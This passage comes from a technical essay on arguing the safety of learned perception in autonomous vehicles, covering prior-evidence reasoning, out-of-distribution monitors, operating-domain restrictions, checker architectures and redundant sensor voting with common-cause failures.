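The third belief allows the winter record to count as evidence for summer. In the example, it rests on the share of adverse scenarios, which falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. The argument is reasonable but fragile. The advantage disappears if adverse scenarios in summer are on average 56% more dangerous than those in winter, perhaps because of low sun and children playing outside.

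Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assess the claim that a car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, their confidence in the claim is 84.4% without any winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Further winter driving raises it very little. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

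The confidence figures look somewhat too high. Without a winter record, the formula from the previous section applies, and it gives 82.7%. With the record, the following set of beliefs satisfies all three of the assessor's conditions:

| Weight | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
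| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |

Applying Bayes' rule to this table gives a confidence of 84.7% after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios. A worst-case method can't give a higher figure unless it uses some further belief. The broad conclusion still holds, because by this calculation the 1,000 winter scenarios count for only about as much as 160 summer scenarios.

The table also shows that a longer winter record can lower confidence, which drops to about 76% after 10,000 winter scenarios without a failure. A clean record that long fits best with a car that never fails in winter, which in this table is the car that is too dangerous in summer. An assessor with good reason to believe that the car may be free of faults in both seasons can prevent this drop, because the clean record then supports that belief too. Salako and Muhammad mention a study of changing vehicles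 that includes prior confidence in freedom from faults. In that study, driving from before the change can strengthen a claim when there is little evidence from after it.

The 2026 analysis keeps the car fixed and leaves software changes to future work, though Zhao and colleagues had already applied similar reasoning to new software versions in their study of road testing. Whether the operating conditions or the software changes, the old record counts only to the extent that the assessor can justify believing the change made nothing worse, and the record itself can't provide that justification.

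An operator with little evidence from the new conditions can expand a service in stages, claiming safety at each stage only for a limited stretch of further driving. Salako and Muhammad describe this approach, called "confidence bootstrapping", which Bishop and colleagues proposed. Claiming safety for a short stretch takes much less evidence than for a long one. Even a detector that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 97% chance of getting through the next 30 without a failure, and if it does, those 30 count as evidence from the new conditions.

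## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

However carefully an operator expands a service, the vehicle will sometimes meet things that nobody tested. A runtime monitor is meant to keep the vehicle safe when that happens. It checks the function or its surroundings during operation and can trigger a fallback, such as an emergency stop. The safety argument is that tests show the person detector works on familiar inputs, the monitor recognises unfamiliar ones, and the fallback protects people while the detector is unreliable. If all of this holds, the developers don't have to know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Specialists call inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) when they are unlike those in training and testing.

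### How much a monitor has to catch

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, that 30% of unfamiliar inputs would make the detector fail, and that the monitor catches 90% of them. The failures that still get through are

1/10,000 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) = 3 in a million

If the target is 1 in a million, the monitor has to catch about 97% of unfamiliar inputs, which leaves no room for failures on familiar ones. If the developers reserve half of the target for those failures, the monitor has to catch 98.3%. The required share also depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. Based on the encounter log in the earlier example, 1 encounter in 2,000 would be of a new kind, and at that rate the monitor would have to catch 99.3%.

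A monitor that raises an alarm at every input will catch every unfamiliar one, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor raises a false alarm for 5% of familiar inputs. A shuttle with 500 encounters a day would then stop needlessly about 25 times a day. It would stop for something unfamiliar about once in 22 days, and only one alarm in 1,850 would prevent a failure. To have only one needless stop a day, the shuttle would need a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and the monitor would then miss more unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) therefore recommends that developers specify both rates together instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

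### How monitors recognise unfamiliar inputs

The easiest method uses the network's confidence. A classifier gives each class a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100%. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest percentage is low. But softmax divides the 100% among only the classes the network was trained on, so an unfamiliar input can still get a high percentage. If the only classes are "person" and "empty aisle", and a horse scores 4 for "person" and 1 for "empty aisle", softmax gives "person" 95% and the monitor raises no alarm.

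Another method measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's feature space. The features are the numbers that the network computes just before its final scores. A common version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

1. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the features of each.
2. They calculate the average features of each class, and how much the features vary around those averages.
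3. For a new image, the monitor measures the distance to each class average, counting a deviation as large if that feature normally varies little.
4. It takes the smallest of these distances as the image's score.
5. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that 95% of familiar images stay below.

In an invented example, images of people have two independent features. The first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Measured in standard deviations, an image with features 13 and 4.5 has a squared distance from the average of (3 ÷ 2)² + (0.5 ÷ 0.5)² = 3.25. For an image with features 11 and 6, it is (1 ÷ 2)² + (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16.25. If the features follow a normal distribution, the threshold is about 6, so only the second image raises an alarm, although it is closer to the average in plain distance.

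A monitor can also use reconstruction error. Engineers train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild familiar images. It should rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the monitor raises an alarm if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. Hodge and colleagues report that this method is less accurate for inputs near the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar, and that combining it with the Mahalanobis distance helps.

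Finally, the monitor can check the conditions of the ODD directly, using a rain gauge, a light meter and the speedometer. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) apply this approach to automated valet parking. They start from the hazard of not detecting an object, trace which conditions contribute to it, and divide each condition into bands. For example, rain is light below 0.25 cm per hour and heavy from 0.77 cm per hour. They then refine the limits using rules that a program learns from simulated drives.

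Engineers can read such rules and find mistakes in them. As printed, one learned rule places a car driving at 60 km/h in moderate rain outside the ODD, while another places the same car inside it. Another pair permits fast driving in very heavy rain if visibility is at most 2,615 metres, but not if visibility is better. A reviewer would probably notice this quickly, whereas a similar error in a network's feature space could stay hidden. However, direct checks cover only conditions that somebody has listed and that a sensor can measure. They cannot check whether a pedestrian is carrying a mattress, for example, because no sensor measures that.

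### What counts as unfamiliar

Burton and Herd raise three doubts about using out-of-distribution detection in a safety argument for pedestrian recognition. Engineers may be unable to define which inputs are outside the distribution, they may have tested the detector on the wrong rare inputs, and unfamiliarity may not cause the failures.

The problem of definition comes partly from the existence of two boundaries. One surrounds the ODD, and the other surrounds what the network has actually learned. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it, because it occurs in only a few training images. For the person detector, the combinations might look like this:

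| | The network has learned it | The network has not learned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the ODD | An adult crossing in daylight | A person carrying a mattress |
| Outside the ODD | An adult in slightly more rain than the ODD permits | A person in a blizzard |

A rain gauge can identify both cases in the bottom row, but detecting the person with the mattress requires a monitor that examines the image. To specify that monitor, engineers would have to state which images of people count as familiar, so they would again face the problem of defining a pedestrian. Burton and Herd therefore recommend the same remedies for both problems, either detecting all obstacles instead of just people or restricting the environment.

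Researchers who build test sets for OOD detection can mistakenly label familiar inputs as unfamiliar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a widely used benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar images included a class that the network had been trained on. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

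### Whether detectors answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that, even with a correct benchmark, neither confidence nor feature distance shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence shows whether the network is unsure which of its known classes to choose, and feature distance shows whether the input's features are unusual. A network learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart, and these may not include the ones that would make a new object look unusual.

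In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 0.537. For larger networks, the experiments used an additional classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real monitor wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier made errors on the harder test sets, and no method that uses the same features can avoid them. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis distance's performance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image worked worse on others.

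One common remedy is to train the network to be unsure about a collection of odd images. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this improved detection in most cases but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images of known classes. A person detector trained this way might recognise fewer people in fog. Another remedy is to use larger models with more varied training data. These do better, but even a very large one had an error of over 5% that no choice of detection method could remove.

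A monitor that models the familiar data and raises an alarm at improbable inputs can perform worse with a correct model than with a wrong one. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which familiar readings follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the correct model of the familiar readings, −3 and 3 are equally improbable, although 3 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. The monitor's AUROC is then about 0.86. Under a badly wrong model centred far below zero, higher readings are less probable, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. The best monitor depends on where the unfamiliar readings lie, which the familiar data don't show.

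*Decodable but Not Detectable* describes its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, because the benchmark error could be removed but the limitation they describe cannot. So some poor published results may reflect faulty benchmarks, but the main criticism still holds. That criticism does not rule out monitors that look for particular, named kinds of surprise, since knowing the kind helped so much in the experiments. But developers who can name a kind of surprise can also test for it in advance, so such monitors help least with surprises that nobody foresaw.

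### Measuring detection on rare inputs

To show that the monitor catches 97% of the unfamiliar inputs that would cause a failure, engineers need to test it on about 90 of them without a miss, by the 3 ÷ r rule. In the invented example, such inputs make up 3 in 100,000, so collecting 90 takes about three million encounters, as many as it would take to show directly that the whole system fails less than once in a million. The two totals always match because rarer inputs require fewer examples but take longer to collect. A monitor therefore saves testing only if engineers can produce realistic unfamiliar inputs instead of waiting for them.

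Burton and Herd suggest dedicated tests with synthetic and altered images, but it is difficult to choose images that resemble the unfamiliar inputs that will occur during operation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then correctly assigned bottles and cans to "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, so a test using only bottles would have overstated its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

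Recent benchmark results vary just as widely. The table below enters some of them into the monitor calculation, with 5% false alarms throughout. It includes results from *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a detector for language models and tests it on text summarisation:

| Method and test | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Failures that would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence, photographs, average over 14 models (Li and colleagues) | Under 40% | Over 18 in a million |
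| Confidence, sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset (Li and colleagues) | Under 5% | Over 28 in a million |
| *AP-OOD*, average of four tests | 84% | 5 in a million |
| *AP-OOD*, best of the four | 97% | 1 in a million |

The last column only gives a sense of scale, since none of these tests involved a vehicle's camera. A monitor that catches under 5% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms for 5% of familiar ones is no better than flagging inputs at random. The best result would just meet the target, but *AP-OOD* missed 30% on another of its four tests. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of several scoring methods for images. None was best on every dataset and model, although plain softmax confidence did best overall.

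### Whether detection can be guaranteed

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examine whether some method could work for every kind of unfamiliar input, given enough familiar data, and reach a largely negative answer. They call detection learnable if a method's error approaches the lowest possible as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

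Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone fails in general if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a blurred upright shape can be either a familiar coat rack or an unfamiliar statue. The best rule is to accept the shape if statues are rare and to raise an alarm if they are common. The training data contain no statues and so don't show how common they are, which means no method trained on them can approach the best rule in both cases.

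Detection can also be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because infinitely many boundaries fit the same familiar data. For ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible images of the size discussed earlier has more than 362,000 digits, so meeting it helps little in practice. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC. However, they also find that detection is learnable for images if the unfamiliar ones clearly differ in both content and style, and they conclude that different situations need different methods.

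Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough by itself to make detection learnable, but show that a gap between them is. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the monitor can accept inputs within τ of a training example and raise an alarm for all others. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill the familiar region. If that region has a limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how much data will be enough.

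The amount of data may still be enormous. If each input consists of five numbers and engineers divide each number's range into tenths, they need 100,000 examples to cover every combination. For 50 numbers, they need 10^50. The gap is also an assumption about the world. In the fenced aisle, the operator can help create it by admitting only staff, pallets and vehicles. On a city street, a person in a costume can look as much or as little like an ordinary pedestrian as they wish. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. A safety argument would have to show that its own setting has them too.

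### Failures on familiar inputs

Finally, Burton and Herd question whether unfamiliar inputs contribute much to the failure rate. In the earlier city example, the detector failed in about 21 of 10,000 encounters, and 20 of those failures involved half-hidden people. Such people are common on city streets and presumably in the training data too, so a perfect monitor for unfamiliar inputs would not flag them, and nearly all of the failures would remain.

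Harmless unfamiliar inputs can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose it catches 96% of the unfamiliar inputs that the detector would handle correctly, but only 76% of those that would make it fail. The overall detection rate is still 90%, but 7 failures in a million get through instead of 3. This could easily happen, because the detector may misclassify an input that closely resembles the wrong class, and the monitor may fail to flag it as unfamiliar for the same reason.

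For safety, the monitor should recognise inputs on which the detector will fail, whether or not they are familiar. Some of what Li and colleagues count as errors may therefore be useful. They found that confidence is low for familiar photographs that show several kinds of object, and hard to distinguish from the confidence for unfamiliar photographs. A vehicle probably ought to slow down in both cases. Their criticism matters more where the network is confident and wrong. The SNLI result in the table may be less alarming than it looks, since SNLI has the same task as the network's training data and the network may have answered many of the questions correctly.

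Burton and Herd recommend targeted experiments to find out how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how often they lead to errors. In the calculation, these rates are 1 in 10,000 and 30%. For the aisle, a few months of logs might give a usable estimate of both. For the city, a developer could measure the error rate only on the unfamiliar inputs collected so far, and the heavy-tail argument implies that most of the others would be of different kinds.

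### What happens after the alarm

So far, the calculation has assumed that the fallback is harmless. If a fallback causes an accident with probability h and the monitor raises an alarm for a share a of inputs, the total becomes

failures that get through + a · h

With an alarm rate of 5%, 90% detection and invented values for h, the same monitor gives very different results:

| Where the vehicle stops | Probability that stopping causes an accident | Total accidents and failures |
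| --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse aisle | 1 in 10 million | 3 in a million |
| Shuttle route | 1 in 100,000 | 3.5 in a million |
| Motorway lane | 1 in 1,000 | 53 in a million |

Without a monitor, the total would be 30 in a million, so the monitor raises the total on the motorway. Since only one alarm in 1,850 prevents a failure, stopping is worthwhile only if fewer than one stop in 1,850 causes an accident.

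In the aisle, stopping is an almost ideal fallback because the vehicle needs only its brakes and nobody is following at speed. A car on a motorway would have to reach the hard shoulder, so it would need to find a gap in the traffic and check that nobody is standing beside a broken-down car. It would have to do this using cameras and networks that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable.

Handing over to a person takes time, and at 120 km/h a car travels 330 metres in ten seconds. Alarms may also come at once if they share a cause, as the requests from Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

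An earlier warning gives the vehicle more options for responding. Hodge and colleagues describe a monitor for autonomous ships that uses a simulated copy of the vessel to predict its next state and checks whether that state would be unfamiliar. This helps with gradual changes, such as worsening weather, but does little for sudden ones, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

At a railway crossing, the right response to an alarm changes within a few metres. Suppose the shuttle is 6 metres long and approaches a crossing 15 metres wide at 20 km/h. It needs 10.5 metres to stop, so its last chance to stop short of the crossing comes 10.5 metres before it. From that point, the shuttle takes nearly six seconds to clear the crossing completely. It should stop if the alarm comes before that point, but if the alarm comes later it should normally keep going, unless the unfamiliar object might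 be a person on the tracks. The operator of a surveyed route can mark the crossing on the shuttle's map and write a rule for it. But a city car may be diverted onto streets where nobody has marked the places where it must not stop, and would have to recognise them itself.

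## Restricting the task, the environment and the function's authority

Engineers can restrict where and when a vehicle drives, which manoeuvres it performs, and how much a learned function may decide on its own. For example, an operator who cannot show that the shuttle copes with a railway crossing can choose a route without one. A good restriction removes the need for a claim that nobody could have supported, but it usually makes the vehicle less useful.

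### What each restriction buys

Reducing speed has the most predictable effect. With the braking figures used earlier, lowering the shuttle's speed from 20 to 12 km/h shortens its stopping distance from 10.5 to 4.4 metres. The detector then has to find people in the shuttle's path only within 4.4 metres, where they fill much more of the image. An impact at 12 km/h also has about a third of the energy of one at 20 km/h. However, a three-kilometre trip takes 15 minutes instead of 9, which is slower than many passengers could cycle.

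Restrictions on access, lighting and routes reduce what the vehicle can encounter. The three settings differ mainly in how many of these restrictions the operator can impose:

| Setting | What the operator controls | Claims that become supportable | Claims that stay hard | What is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse aisle | Fence, vests, lamps, speed | The vehicle stops for anything in its path; a failure rate from a log of all encounters | Nobody gets in without training | Staff can't cross freely, and 200 metres take over two minutes |
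| Shuttle route | Route, speed, hours of service | A safe stopping place on every stretch; failure rates for common daytime encounters | The detector copes with whatever the public brings onto the road | Service after dark and off the route |
| Open city traffic | The vehicle's own speed, and perhaps the weather it drives in | Rates of common outcomes, after a great deal of driving | Almost anything about rare encounters before launch | Little |

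Every restriction also requires the safety argument to show that the restriction holds. Suppose somebody without a vest gets into the aisle in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the detector misses one in ten such people. These misses alone add one failure per 100,000 encounters. A switch that stops the vehicle whenever the gate opens would remove most of these failures. The argument would then rely on the gate switch instead of the neural network in those cases, and engineers have long-established methods for showing that such a switch works.

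Barriers and signals serve a similar purpose on the Docklands Light Railway, the driverless London line that McDermid and colleagues give as an example of a controlled environment. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a more recent example from a robotics competition in a simulated warehouse. Researchers added a program that checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator during operation, against limits derived from standards for robots that work beside people. The check is independent of how the robot plans its movements, but it requires knowing where the person is, which is far easier in a simulator than in a real warehouse.

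### Restricting a car on a public motorway

Carmakers can choose when their system drives on a motorway, even though they can't fence the motorway off. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW argued for the safety of its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. The paper explains the method using a simplified version, which also hands over to the driver in rain and before construction sites and motorway exits. If the driver doesn't respond, it stops the car in its lane.

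For each hazard, the developers can accept the risk, change the product or write a safety requirement. Werling and colleagues illustrate the choice with three cases, whose numbers are examples:

- A tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead. They estimate six such events per billion hours of driving, of which one in ten causes a severe injury, and accept the risk.
- The car changes lanes when it shouldn't. The failure rate they would have to achieve looks unrealistic with the intended sensors, so they drop automatic lane changes from the product.
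- A stopped vehicle blocks part of the lane. This happens once in 50 hours, so the developers have to require that the car avoids a collision.

According to the paper, changing the product is usually the option that reduces risk most. But restricting the conditions in which a system operates can also make the safety target harder to reach. BMW's criterion is that the system should cause less harm than human drivers, so if people drive relatively safely in the restricted conditions, the system has to be safer still. In the paper's example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. By the 3 ÷ r rule, showing that a system does no worse would take 20 million hours without a severe or fatal injury. A smaller domain makes the hazards easier to list, but test driving remains an impractical way to demonstrate very low injury rates.

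### Two published arguments

The 2021 argument that Burton and Herd regard as convincing appears in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, by Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues. It concerns a classifier that judges from tyre noise whether the road is dry. Microphones in the car's wheel housings record the noise, and the chassis control adapts the suspension or the spoiler to the classifier's result.

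Reporting "dry" on a wet road is dangerous because the car may respond wrongly, but reporting "not dry" on a dry road only makes the control overcautious. The designers could therefore have the function report "not dry" whenever predictions conflict. A person detector on a motorway has no such harmless default, because braking when nobody is there can cause a crash.

The learning method is also easy to examine. Training produces one typical sound pattern, or prototype, for each class, and a formula that adjusts the "dry" prototype to the current situation. On the road, the function measures how far the new sound is from the adjusted prototype and reports "dry" only if the distance is below a threshold. Engineers could check whether the prototypes made physical sense. Small changes in the sound can't cause unexpected jumps in the output, so the engineers needed fewer road tests to cover influences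 such as tread depth.

Even this function depends on many properties of the tyres, the road surface and the medium that carries the sound. The engineers listed these properties and found too many combinations to test, so they used expert judgement to reduce the number. For example, they tested only the smallest and largest tyres, because they could find no way in which tyre size and the other properties would reinforce each other. They then checked the list with field tests and revised it when they found anomalies it couldn't explain.

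Burton and colleagues make only a qualitative argument that the classifier is robust across the conditions they modelled, and they support it with structured tests. They don't derive a failure rate, and they leave open how detailed the list of conditions must be and when testing can stop. The method also generalises poorly to completely new road surfaces. They recommend that a qualified outsider examine the argument, so they did not regard it as settled.

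*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) takes on a harder task, emergency braking for pedestrians. It presents a complete safety case for the learned component of the SMIRK braking system, but only within a narrow simulated domain. A simulator is the most effective way available to restrict the environment, because its operators decide which pedestrians, clothes and weather exist. They can also draw as many encounters as they like from a profile they know exactly, which removes much of the difficulty of a real street. As with other simulator results, a claim about real pedestrians would need separate evidence.

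The tyre classifier works on real roads but gives a yes-or-no answer with a safe default. SMIRK recognises pedestrians, but in an environment its developers control. Neither case combines a hard task with an open environment.

### What AMLAS, SACE and ISO/PAS 8800 ask about the setting

Developers can take the structure of such arguments from AMLAS, a six-stage process for building the safety case of a learned component, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. In the first stage, developers describe the system that will contain the component, its role there, the environment and the hazards. Paterson and colleagues say that a safety claim can only be made relative to these. For example, if a road-sign detector assigns a stop sign on a motorway exit to the main carriageway, the car may brake abruptly in fast traffic,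 so an error in position can be as dangerous as failing to recognise a sign.

SACE, from the same group at the University of York, covers the whole autonomous system. McDermid and colleagues divide SACE into eight phases, the first of which produces an "operational domain model", a more general term for the ODD. Developers must argue that this model correctly defines the scope of safe operation and that they have identified all the relevant operating scenarios within it. A robot that helps people in a retirement home may be physically identical to one in a factory, but its hazards are different, so developers must repeat this work for each place.

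SACE also has a phase for operation outside the intended domain, because its designers consider it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay inside it. Returning control to a human at that point may be impractical or unethical. A drone for inspecting underground mines, another case in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, has to handle such a situation when it loses its signal. Its developers concentrated on making it retrace its path and land safely. That plan is reasonable in a tunnel the drone has just flown through, but a car on a motorway can't go back the way it came if rain takes it outside its intended domain.

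ISO/PAS 8800 requires less work on the setting, since it takes the requirements on the vehicle as given. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, note that the standard treats the safety argument as an activity that lasts for the system's whole life. They want developers to start the argument in the concept phase and revise it during operation, and they warn against assembling it from finished documents just before release. Starting early is particularly important for restrictions. A team that discovers in the last month before release that it can't argue that night driving is safe will find it hard to remove night driving from a product the company has already advertised.

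All three leave the developer with the same difficulty in a city. SACE identifies the need to support the claim that the list of scenarios is complete, but a developer who follows every phase still has no evidence that would establish this for an open environment.

### Letting something simpler overrule the network

Designers can also leave the environment as it is and restrict what the learned function may do. An earlier version of the tyre-noise classifier had so little influence on the car that ordinary quality management was enough. To get more benefit from it, the developers considered loosening the limits on that influence. This raised the requirement to ASIL B, the second of the four levels ISO 26262 uses for safety requirements, because a wrong answer could do more harm even though the classifier's task was the same.

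A limit can be simple. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping assistant that could, in principle, wrench the steering wheel out of the driver's hands. A limiter prevents this by capping the steering force, and it needs no camera. The driver corrects errors below the cap, so the developers may have to show only that the assistant fails less than once in 1,000 hours, which is feasible in road tests. This argument depends on an attentive driver, because even a small steering error takes the car out of its lane if nobody corrects it.

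A driverless vehicle needs a component to make the corrections a driver would otherwise make. In the Doer/Checker/Fallback design that Salako and Muhammad use, a learned channel proposes a movement, a checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback brings the vehicle to a safe state after a rejection. The warehouse operator could build a checker from a laser scanner that stops the vehicle if anything comes within 1.5 metres of its front. At 5 km/h, the vehicle needs 1.2 metres to stop. The person detector may slow the vehicle earlier for smoother driving, but it may never cancel a stop.

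With this arrangement, the safety argument for people ahead of the vehicle depends on the scanner and the brakes. If the network misses someone, the vehicle only has to brake harder. The argument still doesn't cover a worker who steps in from the side at half a metre, so the operator needs the painted line for that case.

In the city, the checker needs additions that make it more complicated and more like the function it is supposed to check. At 50 km/h, it has to look at least 23 metres ahead, and on a bend there may be a row of parked cars within that distance straight ahead. The checker has to determine where the lane goes to avoid braking for them. It also has to predict which pedestrians near the kerb will step out, to avoid braking for every one.

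The checker's power to brake also needs a limit. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through an example from ISO 21448 in which unintended emergency braking must be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The designers of a checker for public roads must therefore show that it brakes when necessary and rarely brakes without reason.

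### Two out of three

BMW addresses this conflict by having several channels vote on emergency braking. In the simplified architecture that Werling and colleagues present, a driving channel optimised for comfort normally controls the car. Three separate channels use radar, camera and lidar (a laser scanner), and each checks whether the car keeps a safe distance. If at least two request emergency braking, the car brakes, regardless of what the comfort channel has planned. A single faulty channel therefore cannot prevent a necessary stop or cause a needless one.

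Voting also changes how much test data the developers need. In the paper's example, the three sensors go through 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Starting from no knowledge of the failure rates, a Bayesian estimate for each sensor is (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), which gives

p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002, p₃ = 3/1002

The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same person. If they fail independently, the probability of that is

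p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Testing the car as a whole, without looking inside, would require about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the design cuts the required data by a factor of about 100. This is a calculation under stated assumptions, and Werling and colleagues do not present it as a saving BMW measured.

The factor grows for rarer failures. The partially blocked lane occurs once in 50 hours, and in the example one collision in ten is fatal. To keep deaths from this hazard to one per billion hours, the car may fail in at most 5 out of 10 million such situations. Estimating so low a rate directly would take about two million successful trials, too many to stage on a test track. Three equally good, independent channels could each fail once in about 2,450 trials and still meet the limit together, and running that many trials without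 a failure is tedious but possible.

ISO 26262 is stricter. It lets developers build redundant channels to a lower integrity level only if each channel meets the safety requirement by itself. None of the three channels does, so developers must build all of them to the integrity level of the whole function.

### When channels fail together

The calculation multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if a miss by one sensor makes a miss by another no more likely. Take two channels that each fail once in 1,000 encounters, and suppose that a certain share of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as glare for two cameras:

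| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail | Compared with independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in a million | – |
| 0.1% | 2 in a million | 2 times as often |
| 1% | 11 in a million | 11 times |
| 5% | 51 in a million | 51 times |

In the last row, almost all the joint failures come from the common cause. Improving the channels in other ways would hardly reduce these failures, and neither would adding a third camera that the same glare disables.

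Glare can make joint failures more common even if the channels don't fail at exactly the same glare. Suppose glare occurs in one encounter out of 100, and each channel misses 9% of people in glare and one in 10,000 otherwise. Each channel still fails in about one in 1,000 encounters overall. Even if their misses are independent within each condition, both fail in about 81 of every million encounters, because most of their misses occur in glare.

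Using different kinds of sensor reduces this problem but does not remove it. Werling and colleagues mention that radar and lidar can both fail to distinguish a stationary object from its background, as in the case of the blocked lane. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors. It also points out that a vehicle may have a capability in general but lack it in one region around the vehicle. For example, three forward-facing sensors provide no redundancy for detecting a cyclist who approaches from the side.

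Learned channels have a further weakness, since an image that is hard for one network tends to be hard for others. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) tested neural networks on simple classification problems. Their errors were correlated, and combining the networks helped far less than it would have if the errors had been independent. The paper concludes that redundancy doesn't necessarily solve the testing problem. Simple classification is much simpler than perception in a car with three kinds of sensor, so the result doesn't show how strongly BMW's channels are correlated. But it makes independence a poor default assumption for networks. The developers in the BMW example train the channels on separate datasets for this reason.

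Independence between the channels was supposed to reduce the amount of testing, but establishing it by random testing cancels that reduction. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of one channel's failures also defeat the other, engineers need 60 failures of the first channel, all of which the second catches. If the first channel fails once in 1,000 encounters, that takes about 60,000 encounters. Showing that the share is below 0.1% takes 3,000 failures, or about three million encounters. Engineers would need as many encounters to show directly that both channels fail together less than once in a million.

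The saving has to come from knowing what makes the channels fail. BMW's method uses designed experiments to look for these factors. In an example with four suspected factors, including rain and the angle of the stopped vehicle, the engineers test all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each. These 96 runs showed that the angle matters, particularly at higher speed. An earlier series of 100 runs that changed one factor at a time had not shown this. The data are synthetic, so the right answer was known. A factor that affects several channels stays in the model even if its effect on each is weak. The engineers then simulate the system with these dependencies included.

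This is a more credible basis than assuming independence, but it covers only the factors that someone has listed. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed published ways to reduce road testing and found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them. None could replace road testing entirely.

Restricting the domain can help by removing a common cause of failure. If the vehicle in the glare example never drives in glare, each channel fails once in 10,000 encounters, and both fail together once in 100 million. If the vehicle wrongly keeps driving in one glare encounter out of 100, both fail together about 0.8 times in a million encounters. That rate is 80 times higher than with perfect enforcement, but 100 times lower than with no restriction. A cheap light sensor could therefore improve safety more than a third camera.

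### Earning a wider domain

A restriction needn't be permanent. A shuttle that carries passengers only in daylight still collects evidence about its brakes, its passengers and the people on its route, and the operator can use this evidence to argue for relaxing the restriction. In Bishop and colleagues' "confidence bootstrapping", the staged approach described earlier, the argument for each stage depends on a conservative lower bound, calculated with CBI, on the probability of completing that stage without a failure.

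An invented example shows how such a bound behaves. Before the launch, the shuttle's engineers are 90% confident that it has no fault that could make it hit somebody on this route in daylight. They assume the worst about the remaining 10%. After n encounters without a failure, the probability of a failure in the next k encounters is at most

the maximum over x of 0.1 · (1 − x)ⁿ · [1 − (1 − x)ᵏ] ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − x)ⁿ]

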